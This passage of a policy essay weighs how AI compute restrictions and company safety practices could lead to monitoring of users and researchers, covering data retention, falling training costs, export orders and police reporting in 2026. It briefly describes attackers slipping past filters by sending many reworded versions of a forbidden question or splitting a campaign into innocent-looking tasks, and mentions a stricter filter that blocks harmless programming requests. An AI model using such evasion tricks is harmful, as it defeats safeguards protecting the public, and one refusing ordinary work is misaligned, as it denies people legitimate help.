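Who has to give that permission depends on who is asking. A foreign inspector could get only the kind of report that both countries had agreed on, and the operator would have every reason to enforce this. Cankaya assumes, as the worst case, that a government and all its companies are working together to deceive the inspector, so his design treats them as one party. This assumption is sensible for a treaty, and the design protects American data from the Chinese government and vice versa. But it was never meant to protect citizens from their own government, which could go to the company that holds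 the readable records.

The design would also create some of those records. The operator has to be able to produce the data behind any fingerprint for as long as an inspector might ask for it, which usually means storing it. A company that would have deleted a conversation after answering might have to keep it for months. Even if inspectors never abused their position, hackers could steal more private text and police could request more of it. If inspectors had to make their requests within a day, the company could delete almost everything after that, but nobody could later recheck the deleted records with better software.

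### Zero data retention in Plan A

A promise to delete conversations therefore conflicts with checking them afterwards, which is presumably why Plan A limits the promise. If every tier of computing reached the cap that 1a3orn reports, about 0.0001% of the total would have full zero data retention, about 0.1% would have the weaker, probabilistic promise, and the remaining 99.9% would have neither. The Plan A author who replied to the essay didn't dispute the caps.

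The plan's description of its data centres supports 1a3orn's broader point. Most everyday uses, such as chatbots, medicine and law, would count as lower risk and could run with zero data retention, but only models behind the frontier could have it in full. Uses of AI to build robots or do research relevant to engineered pandemics would have to be logged. The plan would move all the high-risk logs, and some lower-risk ones from uses without zero data retention, to research data centres under guard so that safety researchers could study them. The plan therefore allows some access to what ordinary customers write, even if governments keep their promises.

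The share of computing power understates how many conversations would be private, though, because chatting takes very little computing compared with running a factory full of robots. If a billion people shared the 100,000 H100-equivalents that have full protection, there would be one for every 10,000 people. Suppose, for illustration, that each H100-equivalent could produce 2,000 words a second with a small model. Everyone could then get about 17,000 words a day, which is plenty for a chat but not for an AI agent that works all day.

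The more serious limitation is that the private models would not be as good as the best ones. Someone facing a serious illness, a difficult lawsuit or an election campaign will want the best AI available, but under Plan A they would have to choose between the best advice and a full promise of privacy. This choice would come up constantly, because most of the economy would be running on AI by then.

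Some customers have more privacy today than they would under Plan A. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) says the company doesn't keep the prompts or answers of eligible API customers, who connect their own software to its models, and that employees can't review them. The exception is images that may show child sexual abuse, which OpenAI keeps for manual review because American law requires it to report such material. A business that has this arrangement for a frontier model would lose it under Plan A. A person who now uses a chatbot without that promise might gain some privacy by switching to one of Plan A's older models.

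Data retention practices are also changing. Axios reports that OpenAI wants to look for dangers that show up only over several exchanges, while Anthropic has announced a 30-day retention rule for its most capable models. OpenAI's new system would let customers keep the data on their own machines or have OpenAI store it encrypted, with the customer holding the keys. Because companies were already moving away from zero retention for the best models in 2026, Plan A should be compared with a future in which some data is kept anyway.

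Letting customers keep the encryption keys might also help with inspections. An operator could store encrypted records and ask the customer to unlock only those an inspector samples. A customer with something to hide might refuse, so the treaty would need a rule about refusals. The police could still try to make the customer hand over the key.

One commenter on *AI 2040* proposed a different compromise, in which the service would store only requests that looked dangerous, warn the users who sent them, and delete any that turned out to be harmless. Most people would then never have a message stored. But a program would have to scan every message, and the government might press companies to keep adding topics that count as dangerous.

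The author who replied to 1a3orn asked whether 1a3orn had any proposal for stopping governments from becoming authoritarian. The question is reasonable, since no rival plan has solved that problem either. But the author's concession about zero data retention matters more for the design of inspections. If the plan can tolerate much more computing that nobody can check afterwards, the low cap on private AI is a choice the authors made, and negotiators could change it.

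Bandwidth limits might let governments raise the cap a long way. A device that limits how much data passes between chips works without stored messages, so a data centre could delete every conversation and still show that it wasn't training a large model. But it couldn't show that nobody had asked for help with a pathogen. To guard against such misuse, governments would have to rely on the companies' own filters, which Plan A would keep running even with full zero data retention, or on defences outside AI.

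Another reason 1a3orn wants private AI to be widely available is that millions of ordinary users would give cover to the few whom a government might target. If only a few people use strong encryption, using it makes them look suspicious. A dissident would therefore be safer using a private AI service that many people also used for everyday things like recipes. The same reasoning applies to the best models, which Plan A would never offer with full privacy.

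*Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* says that Washington can already look inside data centres, which is largely right as far as the technology goes. A model has to work on readable text, so the text exists somewhere in the data centre even without a tap, though a tap could add a complete copy.

Domestic law determines whether anyone may search that copy. A legislature could require operators to destroy records after a short period, officials to get a warrant for each record, and the screening software to be published so that outsiders could see what it screens for.

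## Whether enforcement must spread as training gets cheaper

Inspecting a few hundred data centres is enough only if nobody can train a forbidden model anywhere else. That is a safe assumption now, because the most capable models take tens of thousands of chips to train. But the computing power needed for a given level of ability keeps falling, and Matthew Barnett bases his prediction of a police state on that decline. Peter Barnett (no relation), who works at MIRI and wants governments to keep the option of a ban, takes the decline just as seriously in *The Closing Window* (2026).

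### Why the same ability takes less computing power each year

Developers find better algorithms, sometimes in sudden jumps. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* cites an estimate that the transformer, the network design behind today's chatbots, needed about a seventh of the computing power of the designs it replaced. Developers also improve the data by filtering the raw web pages they once used unfiltered and adding text written by other models. They can also train a small model to imitate a larger one. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the larger model's abilities for 3% of the computing power.

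Estimates differ widely on how quickly the compute needed to train a model to a given ability falls. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a two- to sixfold fall each year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates about sixfold, with a range from no fall to fiftyfold. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* looks at how quickly developers can match an ability somebody has already reached, which is the rate that matters most for enforcement.

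The newest estimate, from February 2026, is about tenfold a year. It appears in *The least understood driver of AI progress*, by Anson Ho of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the growth of AI. Ho thinks there is an 80% chance that the true rate lies between twofold and fiftyfold, and admits that his answer might change from day to day. Companies often don't disclose how much computing power they used, and tests of ability stop being useful too quickly to compare models many years apart.

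Suppose, for illustration, that a model becomes dangerous once its training takes 10²⁶ operations. An H100 chip performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, so the run would need about 29,000 chips for 100 days. If the computation needed falls threefold a year, inspectors would have to detect a run on about 120 chips after five years (29,000 divided by 3⁵), and on four or five after eight.

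| Yearly fall | Years until 1,000 H100s are enough | Years until 16 are enough | Years until one is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 4.9 | 10.8 | 14.8 |
| Threefold | 3.1 | 6.8 | 9.4 |
| Tenfold | 1.5 | 3.3 | 4.5 |
| Fiftyfold | 0.9 | 1.9 | 2.6 |

Once a forbidden training run needs only about 1,000 chips, inspecting large data centres is no longer enough, because a university or a medium-sized company could own that many. MIRI's draft treaty would extend inspections to clusters of more than 16 chips, which would keep enforcement working for one to six more years, depending on how fast the number of chips needed falls. After that, a forbidden run would fit in a cluster that nobody has to declare, and eventually in a single machine in an office.

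The limits are weaker than they look because an owner can train for longer. After five years at the threefold rate, an owner with 16 chips could do in two years what 120 chips would do in 100 days. Chips are also getting cheaper. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, reports that the performance per dollar of AI chips has risen 49% a year since 2023. The chips needed in the example would cost about $1.2 billion at the start, $650,000 after five years and $7,000 after eight.

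These timings depend on the starting figure, which nobody knows. If a model becomes dangerous only at 10²⁸ operations, everything in the table happens about four years later at the threefold rate and two years later at the tenfold rate.

### Where the chips are

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15% of the world's working AI computing power at the end of 2025. Together, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI laboratories of Google and Meta probably used less than half, so inspectors who visited only the leading developers would miss most of the world's AI computing power.

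They could find most of the rest in other large data centres. The largest known one, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing power of 1.5 million H100s and could finish the illustrative run in about two days. So inspectors should start with the largest sites, and a restriction that skipped them would be pointless.

Peter Barnett points out that the absolute number of untracked chips can defeat a restriction even when the tracked share is high. The world had about 15.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. If 120 chips were enough for a forbidden run, a government that wanted to rule one out would have to account for all but one chip in 130,000. Locating 98.5%, the share that the AI Futures Project thinks the United States and China could find, would leave about 235,000 missing. The total computing power of the chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year, so the same missing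 percentage represents more computing power every year.

### Whether small projects stay behind

Better algorithms also help a company with 100,000 chips, so a hidden project with 120 chips would still be far behind it. Plan A relies on this gap, since a small secret project would face governments and companies with much better AI. The gap is reassuring if the danger comes from whoever is ahead, but less so if a model can be dangerous without being the most capable. A model that can design a plague is still dangerous when a better model exists elsewhere, unless the better one has helped to build defences.

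A complete halt loses even this protection, because it holds the frontier still while others catch up.

Projects that train models over the internet are far behind the frontier. Scott Alexander's figure of 0.1% of frontier scale matches Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025). In March 2026, Import AI's newsletter *ImportAI 449* (2026) described Covenant 72B, a model with 72 billion weights. About 20 groups, each with eight Nvidia B200 chips, had trained it together on roughly 1.1 trillion tokens. By the usual rule of six operations per weight per token, that took about 5 × 10²³ operations. Epoch AI lists Grok 4 as the largest known run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, so Covenant 72B was also at about 0.1% of frontier scale.

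The computing used to train models over the internet has grown about twentyfold a year, compared with fivefold for frontier models. If both trends continued, internet projects would catch up in five or six years. Epoch AI doubts that this will happen by 2030, because the projects would run short of computers. At its peak, Folding@home, the largest volunteer project so far, could have performed about 2 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days, or 4% of those used to train Grok 4. Spreading a training run over 10,000 sites might also require six times as much computing for the same result.

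If a halt froze the frontier, open training projects like Covenant 72B would catch up in a little over two years at twentyfold annual growth, but they could hardly keep growing that fast under a ban. Anyone could join Covenant 72B, so police could prosecute the organisers of a project like that without searching anybody's home. Even if the number of devices needed fell threefold every year for eight years, a run that once needed Plan A's 400 to 800 million phones and computers would still need around 100,000.

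Companies also spread training over several of their own data centres, as *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) describes. This makes inspection little harder, since each site is large, but the methods are also useful to others. Google DeepMind (2026) announced in April that its Decoupled DiLoCo system can train a model across distant sites at ordinary internet speeds. Some of the research that volunteers need therefore comes from companies that a restriction would regulate, and a government could begin by asking them to stop publishing it.

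In 2026, a training run of 10²⁶ operations still took a building full of specialised chips, so limiting runs of that size did not require total control of the world's computers. Milton Mueller, a scholar of internet governance, thinks the whole effort to govern AI computing is misconceived. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), he calls AI computing "just distributed computing" and says that governing it would require total control of the world's distributed computers. His claim could later become true of limits on models with the same ability, as training them gets cheaper. According to the same paper, governments could lose the ability to detect frontier runs within a decade if training over the internet keeps growing.

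### Whether a restriction would slow the fall

The table assumes that research continues as before, but a strict restriction would change that. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) suggests that two changes account for most of the gains between 2017 and 2023, and that both help much more in large runs than in small ones. One was the move to transformers, which needed about 6 times less computing power than the older design in tiny experiments and 26 times less in experiments 30 times larger. If most improvements work this way, a cap on large runs would slow the fall in costs, and people with small clusters would gain less from each new idea.

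However, the experiments used at most 10¹⁸ operations, and the conclusions are extrapolated to runs 100,000 times larger. Ho also observes that models improved a good deal over the year before he wrote, although training runs had hardly grown. Better data explains this improvement more easily than scale does.

Even so, some of the better data comes from stronger models, which somebody has to train first. Under a complete halt, small projects could copy existing abilities cheaply but would have no new, stronger models to learn from. Plan A would keep supplying such models because it lets the frontier advance.

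People might also stop doing the research. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, guesses that outlawing frontier research would cut the effort that goes into it to 1–10% of its former level, but calls this speculative. If the threefold yearly fall in the chips needed for training then slowed to a tenth of its old speed, going from 29,000 chips to 16 would take nearly 70 years instead of seven. Progress would probably slow by less than that, because a tenth of the researchers, working on the most promising ideas, should find more than a tenth of the improvements.

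*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) adds that law-breakers might find progress harder over time. They would be short of chips, the easy ideas would be gone, and years of unpublished company research might have put the frontier out of their reach. Plan A would remove the last of these obstacles by making companies publish their methods, which would make the leading companies easier to check but also make it harder to restrain everyone else.

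### How governments could lose the ability to restrain AI

*The Closing Window* is about what could leave governments unable to restrain AI even after they decide to. Cheaper training is one possibility, but chips could also spread to too many owners, rival states could refuse inspections, or whole economies could come to depend on ever better AI. Whether anybody trains a dangerous model at all would matter most to how far enforcement must spread.

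A model that took 100,000 chips to train can run on a few. The weights of the top open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive, and nobody knows how to prove to a rival government that every copy is gone. Once a dangerous model existed, inspectors would need to know what people were doing with it, on small clusters as well as large ones. Peter Barnett thinks that if the weights became public, it could be effectively impossible to stop people from running the model. A restriction that began after such a model was built could therefore lead to demands for broad monitoring in its first year, even if training had not become cheaper.

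He defines "catastrophically dangerous" broadly, to include models that could substantially help develop a more dangerous successor, or that someone could modify to do so. In August 2026 he didn't think existing models met this definition, but AI companies were already trying to automate their own research. On this view, monitoring could need to spread soon, and people might disagree about whether that point had already passed.

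If training is spread over many small clusters, he suggests that governments could limit the memory of unmonitored clusters, lower the number of chips that people may own without inspection, have intelligence agencies look for secret projects, or ask internet providers to watch for suspicious data transfers. The last measure would be population monitoring even if the providers looked only at how much data was moving and where it went, because it would involve the traffic of people who have never used AI.

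He wants governments to act before any of this is necessary by tracking chips now, keeping the number of chipmakers small and discouraging sales to small buyers, who could rent computing power instead. Chips would then stay in buildings that inspectors can enter, which would keep inspections manageable. But fewer hospitals and universities would have their own machines, so some people would lose privacy early to reduce the chance that everyone loses it later.

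Nobody knows how many scattered chips would be too many, so he concludes that governments should act early if in doubt. That is reasonable if the first steps are as mild as a register of chips. But a government that doesn't know that threshold can't tell when it can stop. Hobson and Corry's complaint about powers with no natural end therefore applies here, even though few people would be watched at first.

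### Watching researchers

MIRI's draft treaty bans some research largely to avoid having to inspect home computers. If training costs fall threefold a year, the minimum cluster size subject to inspection must shrink at the same pace to keep the same abilities out of reach, so a limit of 16 chips would drop below one chip within three years. According to the draft's explanation, it is doubtful that anyone could monitor consumer computers, and trying to do so is "certainly not morally desirable". Peter Barnett thinks some limits on research would probably be necessary for any restraint lasting more than a few months.

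Much of that research needs very little hardware. About half of the innovations behind the open models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took less than eight H100-equivalents to develop. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster that small. Researchers need more chips to test an idea at full scale, which makes them easier to notice. Before that stage, enforcement has to focus on people.

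Scher lists 28 measures. The mildest is to protect and reward whistleblowers, as the American financial regulator does. It has paid them more than $2 billion since 2010. Inspectors could interview researchers, read papers before publication and put monitoring software on work computers. Researchers in the riskiest jobs might have to work in secure rooms without their phones. The list also includes sting operations, interception of communications and lie detectors, although Scher notes that scientists haven't established that lie detectors are reliable for screening. He has the most confidence in whistleblowers and intelligence agencies for secret projects. For known companies, he has the most confidence in software that checks their code and alerts a person only when it finds something.

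Scher estimates that tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills. Even if a government watched all of them, this would not be broad monitoring, since about a billion people use AI. But the number depends on whom officials count, ranging from thousands if they include only technical staff at the leading companies to tens of millions if they include every software engineer.

Monitoring researchers is still a different kind of intrusion from inspecting chips. A chip inspector learns where a machine is and perhaps what it is doing, while someone who interviews a researcher or reads their messages learns what they think about and whom they talk to. A company that dislikes inspections can sell its chips, but a researcher can't give up what they know and will probably keep thinking about the subject at home. Staff at the CIA and the National Security Agency put up with lie detector tests,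 but they applied for jobs that required them, whereas most AI researchers chose a field in which people published their work freely.

Some enforcement methods would burden researchers less. After the Cold War, governments gave former Soviet scientists incentives not to work on nuclear technology, and a treaty could offer AI researchers similar incentives. It could also rely on whistleblowers to report anyone working outside the known companies, and require a judge's warrant for searches. Scher warns that without adequate safeguards, governments could use some of his proposed measures for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. A ban on vaguely defined "capabilities research" would make such abuse easier than a ban on a short list of named methods.

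Monitoring researchers also works only while people do the research. For when AI models can do it, Scher's list includes programs that scan all user requests and model outputs for forbidden work. To give much confidence, the scanning would have to cover virtually every cluster able to run such a model. A rule that began by monitoring a few thousand scientists would then mean monitoring nearly everyone's use of AI. Governments could instead restrict chips to running approved models, so that nobody had to read users' requests. Film and music companies have tried similar locks on their products, with poor results.

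### How long and how strict

Inspectors could probably enforce a one- or two-year cap on frontier training through large data centres and their owners. At Ho's tenfold rate, they would also need to visit medium-sized clusters after about eighteen months, but organisations own those clusters, and the public would hardly notice.

A five-year pause is harder to judge. MIRI's treaty proposal says that a pause of that length might reduce the risk substantially but probably wouldn't be enough. At the threefold rate, the treaty's 16-chip limit would last more than five years. At the tenfold rate, it would fail after a little more than three years unless the restriction had slowed research by then, which it probably would have. The most likely result is closer monitoring of companies, universities and some researchers.

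If the rule has to keep everyone below a fixed level of AI ability and costs keep falling, broad monitoring could realistically become necessary after about ten years. By then, at the threefold rate, a single chip would be enough to reach that level. Governments would have to search for small computers, scan what people did with AI, or give up the limit. They could put off that choice much longer if limits on research had worked.

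How strict the restrictions are matters about as much as how long they last, because a government that only wants to slow the leading companies can ignore small projects. Peter Barnett accepts that his measures are less useful to governments that will settle for much less certainty. Plan A is in between: it could last more than a decade, but it allows for some hidden chips and allows frontier AI to advance, so governments needn't search for every small cluster as long as defences keep up with what small projects can do.

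Barnett and Scher want a halt that could last decades or even centuries. Chip inspectors would probably enforce it at first, but after a few years it would depend on stopping tens of thousands of researchers, and any AI models able to replace them, from doing the forbidden work. If that failed, only monitoring ordinary computers could keep the halt in force.

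## What AI rules have monitored so far

Matthew Barnett's forecast of a police state and Scott Alexander's forecast of factory auditors both concern restrictions that nobody has adopted. But by late 2026, the United States and Canada had made or proposed enough AI rules to compare with the forecasts. None of these rules caps the computing power a developer may use, so they are a poor test of Plan A or of a long pause. They do show whom governments and companies chose to watch and what they were worried about.

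### Selling chips to China

In January 2026 the US Commerce Department made it easier to export Nvidia's H200 chip to China and Macau. *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* (2026), a summary by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, explains that officials had previously presumed they would refuse a licence, and would now consider each application on its merits. The conditions for this easier review included know-your-customer terms. The new policy is apparently the rule Alexander had in mind when he wrote that AI chipmakers already face know-your-customer duties.

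The exporter must describe how the buyer will stop military, intelligence and weapons users from using the chips over the internet. If the buyer rents out computers, the exporter must list any planned remote customers in China, Russia, Iran and five other places. The exporter must also verify that such a buyer won't give the weights of models trained on the chips to anyone it hasn't named, unless the Commerce Department agrees. An American laboratory with no financial stake in the buyer reviews every shipment before it leaves.

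Some of the remaining paperwork is unrelated to monitoring. For example, exporters must show that Chinese orders won't delay American ones and that the computing power they export won't exceed half of what they ship to American customers.

A Chinese cloud company with 5,000 business customers might therefore have to give the US government all 5,000 names. Someone who used a chatbot running on the same chips wouldn't be on the list, because they aren't renting a computer. So the rule covers the chips' owner and its customers but not the public, roughly as Alexander would predict. But it relies mostly on what companies declare when they apply, and the conditions ArentFox Schiff lists don't include taps or inspections after the sale. Alexander's comparison with Plan A's chip controls therefore seems generous, and we can learn little from the rule about how intrusive real inspections would be.

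### What developers have to report

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, covers companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. Those with revenue above $500 million a year must publish a framework explaining how they will manage catastrophic risks, meaning risks that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. Developers must report a serious safety incident to the state's emergency office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The act also protects employees who report dangers.

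New York and Illinois also have frontier AI laws, and New York's gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. These state laws come closest in the United States to regulating catastrophic AI risk specifically. California's doesn't require companies to identify their users or to keep what those users type.

The federal government has relied on persuasion, at least officially. On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order inviting AI companies to submit their strongest models for up to 30 days of government testing before release. According to *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026), from the British think tank Chatham House, an earlier draft reportedly allowed 90 days until companies lobbied against it. Critics call the scheme licensing, although it is voluntary.

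The critics have a point. In late June, at the administration's request, OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models only to selected partners that the government had approved. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as writing that this wasn't "quite the process that we think is optimal". By then the government had shown what it could do to a company that displeased it, so refusing would have been risky.

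Licensing of this sort still monitors developers. A government tester who tries to make an unreleased model write malicious software learns about the model but not about the public, since it has no public users yet. A bill from Senator Mark Warner would give the National Security Agency access to models, which might alarm people more because the agency mainly intercepts communications. Even so, access to a model before its release is a way to test it, while access to the service once people are using it could expose their conversations.

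### Thirty days of stored messages

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable went on general sale with filters that block many requests about hacking and biology. Anthropic offered Mythos, which has fewer safeguards, only to vetted organisations that defend computer systems.

On the same day, Anthropic began keeping everything customers sent to these models, and all the models' responses, for 30 days. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* (2026) explains that some attacks show up only across many requests. A filter that checks each message separately and keeps no record of it can't detect them. For example, an attacker might send hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden question in the hope that one gets through, or split a spying campaign into small tasks that each look innocent.

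The change affected only businesses that had arranged for zero data retention. Anthropic was already storing consumers' chats. If storage and automatic scanning count as monitoring, companies had begun monitoring most of their users on their own, before any of the rules described here existed.

Anthropic also bars its employees from reading the stored conversations by default. When an automated system flags something, one of a small group of approved reviewers may open it, and each access goes into a log that the reviewers can't alter. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires the company to keep it.

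The policy was still a large change for businesses. The research firm Forrester pointed out in *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* that it overrode zero-retention agreements customers had already negotiated, with no way to opt out. Customers could keep their privacy by staying with older models. Even without a treaty, Anthropic's business customers faced much the same choice in 2026 that Plan A would give people.

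Going by Anthropic's own explanations, no law required it to adopt the retention rule. The company argued that nobody can yet make a model's safeguards impossible to get around, so it had to be able to notice quickly when somebody succeeded. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic defended the rule as part of what made the model safe enough to sell, while admitting that it had "real costs for us with customers". In this case, releasing a powerful model, rather than restricting one, led to more monitoring of users. If Anthropic had kept the model to itself, it would have had no customer messages to store.

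The monitoring turned out to be partly optional, so supporters of restriction shouldn't make too much of this. Constellation Research's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, Mythos 5.1 launch addresses price and data retention* reports that OpenAI and other rivals kept offering zero retention. Anthropic's customers complained, and by the time it launched Fable 5.1 at the end of August, Anthropic had promised a system that would keep the stored data in cloud storage the customer controls. In November, 30-day retention was still the default for the newest model, Fable 5.2. But Anthropic offers eligible businesses zero retention for their internal applications until the new system is ready, according to its *Covered Models* (2026). The filters that check messages as they arrive still apply to everyone.

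The trend away from zero retention, which seemed to make Plan A's privacy rules look better by comparison, had partly reversed within three months. Large customers, who could threaten to buy from another company, got a concession that people with ordinary consumer accounts did not. If a government had imposed the rule on every company, no customer could have avoided it by switching.

### The order of 12 June

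Three days after the launch, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter. Until further notice, the company would need a licence to provide Fable or Mythos "to any destination worldwide or to any ‘foreign person’ wherever located", as quoted in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees, and breaking it could bring criminal penalties.

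Lutnick didn't explain the danger, though he cited laws on technology that a hostile country's military could use for intelligence. Anthropic understood that the government was reacting to a report by Amazon researchers that people could get around some of Fable's safeguards. The company considered the finding minor and thought other models could do the same things. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* reports that, according to the administration, Amazon had raised concerns and Anthropic hadn't taken them seriously.

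Anthropic switched both models off for everybody. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later explained that the company "had no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time". By the company's count, hundreds of millions of people had been able to use the model it withdrew. The National Security Agency also lost access to Mythos, according to Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models*. The European Union had negotiated for weeks for access to Mythos and lost it within days.

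The order was a capability restriction under any definition, since it limited who could use a powerful model. On paper, it required more knowledge of users than any other AI rule of 2026, because Anthropic could comply and keep offering the model only by finding out each user's citizenship. Anthropic shut everyone out instead, so the order led to no checks. A ban on a product is easier to enforce without monitoring people when it applies to everyone than when it applies only to some.

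The shutdown lasted less than three weeks. If the order had stayed in place for a year, American customers would have wanted the model back, and Anthropic would have had a strong commercial reason to start checking passports. Employers would have had to take part too. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), warned businesses that the order could reach beyond people who log in to Claude directly. If a company had built the model into its sales software or programming tools, foreign staff and contractors might be using it without knowing. The firm advised companies to identify those workers.

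This is the best recent evidence for the critics' view. The rule was addressed to a single AI developer, but within days lawyers were telling other companies to consider their own workers' nationality. The concern spread to those companies because the rule distinguished between Americans and foreigners. A compute cap doesn't make that distinction, and neither would a rule that kept a model off the market for everyone.

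The order also bears on the dispute over how easily Washington can use its existing powers over AI companies. One commenter on Plan A argued that using them is difficult, but in June Anthropic had obeyed the order, a private letter, the same day. *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (Just Security, 2026) explains that Commerce regularly sends chip exporters such letters about particular foreign buyers, probably under the same 2018 law, but had never issued an order this broad. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls, told a congressional committee that other agencies hadn't reviewed the order first and that no rule required them to.

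The commenter was partly right, since the administration faced a good deal of criticism and withdrew the order in less than three weeks. But the episode slightly changes the case for Séb Krier's worry about Plan A's remote switches for chips. Washington's power over the models, which some European politicians called a "kill switch", had needed no special hardware.

### Whether users had to identify themselves

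Reports disagree about whether the government demanded identity checks. *Your Anonymous AI Usage Is Coming To An End*, an article in the newsletter Intelligence Briefing, says the order required Anthropic to verify the identity and nationality of anyone who wanted to use Fable 5. The passages Bloomberg quoted from the letter require a licence and don't mention verification. Both versions would have had a similar effect if the order had lasted, but a government goes further when it orders a company to inspect passports than when it lets the company decide how to comply.

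Anthropic introduced identity checks that summer, and the timing made people suspicious. Gizmodo's *Anthropic’s New ID Checks for Claude Won’t Save Fable 5* explains the checks more convincingly than Techzine's *Anthropic may require identity verification for Claude use*, which suggests they might be a way to bring Fable and Mythos back. Anthropic had announced in December that it would look for users under 18 and close their accounts. In April it said it was working with Persona Identities, a company that checks identity documents. It added the checks to its privacy policy on 8 June, four days before Lutnick's letter. An Anthropic engineer said they applied to a small number of users and had no connection with Fable or Mythos.

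The checks also wouldn't have reliably established users' citizenship, because most American states issue driving licences that don't show it, and foreigners on visas can get them. When Fable returned on 1 July, Anthropic offered it to users worldwide, so their nationality no longer mattered.

The checks are still a form of user monitoring, whatever their purpose. According to *Identity verification on Claude*, Anthropic asks some people for a passport or another official photo card, and perhaps a selfie, "for a few use cases" that it doesn't list in full. Its stated purposes are to prevent abuse, enforce its own policies and meet legal obligations. Persona, a contractor, holds the pictures, and Anthropic can look at them there, for instance when someone appeals. Earlier in 2026, researchers found that Persona had been comparing people's biometric data with government watchlists, and the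 chat service Discord dropped its plans to use the company. A small contractor-run programme like this is far from broad monitoring, but it can still expose the people in it quite badly.

### The terms of the return

On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic restore Mythos to a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, but reserved the right to change the list "at any time". About 100 organisations regained access at first, roughly half the number that had been using Mythos models before the shutdown. Fable remained unavailable. According to Wingrove and Metz (2026), in *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*, it helped ease tensions that Tom Brown, an Anthropic co-founder, had gone to see Lutnick while the chief executive, Dario Amodei, kept a low profile in the talks.

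Four days later the government lifted the controls on both models. In the letter, which Reuters saw, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on procedures for these and future models, and report any malicious activity to the government. Commerce could bring the controls back if Anthropic broke these commitments or if circumstances changed.

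The first two conditions concern the developer, as do most of the commitments on Anthropic's own, longer list. The company will give officials earlier access to its strongest models, lend them staff and computing power for tests, and help write a common standard for the industry. It also trained a stricter filter, which blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. This inconveniences programmers but doesn't identify them to anyone.

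The promise to report malicious activity does reach users, and how far it reaches depends on details that neither side has published. Anthropic writes that it will tell the government about "misuse patterns" and share its reports on attackers before publishing them. An official could learn from such a report that a criminal group is using Claude to write ransom notes without learning who any particular customer is. But "any malicious activity" is broad enough to include the name of a customer who asked about breaking into a hospital network, along with everything that customer had typed in the past 30 days. If Anthropic reads the condition narrowly, this is developer monitoring with occasional exceptions. Read broadly, it turns a company's safety records into a source for the police and the intelligence services, and the government can enforce it by threatening to take the product off the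 market again. (A few weeks earlier, a presidential directive had told agencies to end contracts with AI companies that limit how the government uses their technology.)

Retention and reporting also reinforce each other. A duty to report matters more if the company still has the messages, and storing them for thirty days is more worrying if they may not stay with the company. Anthropic chose to retain messages and the government obtained a reporting duty within three weeks of each other, though there is no sign that either planned the combination.

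### The account that OpenAI closed

In June 2025, OpenAI's automated system flagged a ChatGPT account for violent content. Human reviewers examined the account and closed it, but the company didn't call the police because it decided that the messages didn't meet its threshold of a credible and imminent plan. In February 2026, the account's owner attacked a school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killing eight people and injuring 27, according to The Standard. OpenAI then contacted the Canadian police, who confirmed this in the Vancouver Sun's *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT* (2026).

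Nobody can know whether a telephone call in June would have prevented an attack eight months later. User monitoring was already in place and had identified the right person. The argument afterwards was about who should be told what the monitoring finds.

OpenAI responded in a letter to Canada's AI minister. O'Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, wrote that OpenAI had begun loosening its criteria some months earlier. It would now consider telling the police even if a user had not specified the target, means and timing of an attack, and it had brought in mental health experts to help with hard cases. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would have reported the attacker's account under the new criteria. He also disclosed that the attacker had opened a second account, which OpenAI noticed only after the attacker's name became public. The company promised to get better at recognising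 people it had already banned, give the Canadian police a direct contact, and periodically review the sensitivity of its automatic detection.

Lower thresholds for reporting users mean that companies report more innocent people to the police. Suppose a billion people use chatbots, and each year one in 100,000 of them, or 10,000 people, writes something violent enough to worry a reviewer. If ten of them would go on to attack somebody, a company that reported all 10,000 would also be reporting 9,990 people who would not, including novelists, teenagers showing off and people in despair who needed a doctor. A company that waits for a specific plan reports far fewer people but misses some of the ten. Better judgement by reviewers can reduce both kinds of error, but reviewers can see only what users type.

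Recognising banned users has a drawback for privacy, because the surest way to stop them from opening second accounts is to identify every user. O'Leary doesn't mention identity documents, and companies can use weaker signals, such as payment details or a familiar device, but these are easier to get around than a passport check. Another attack by someone with a second account would therefore make passport checks look more reasonable.

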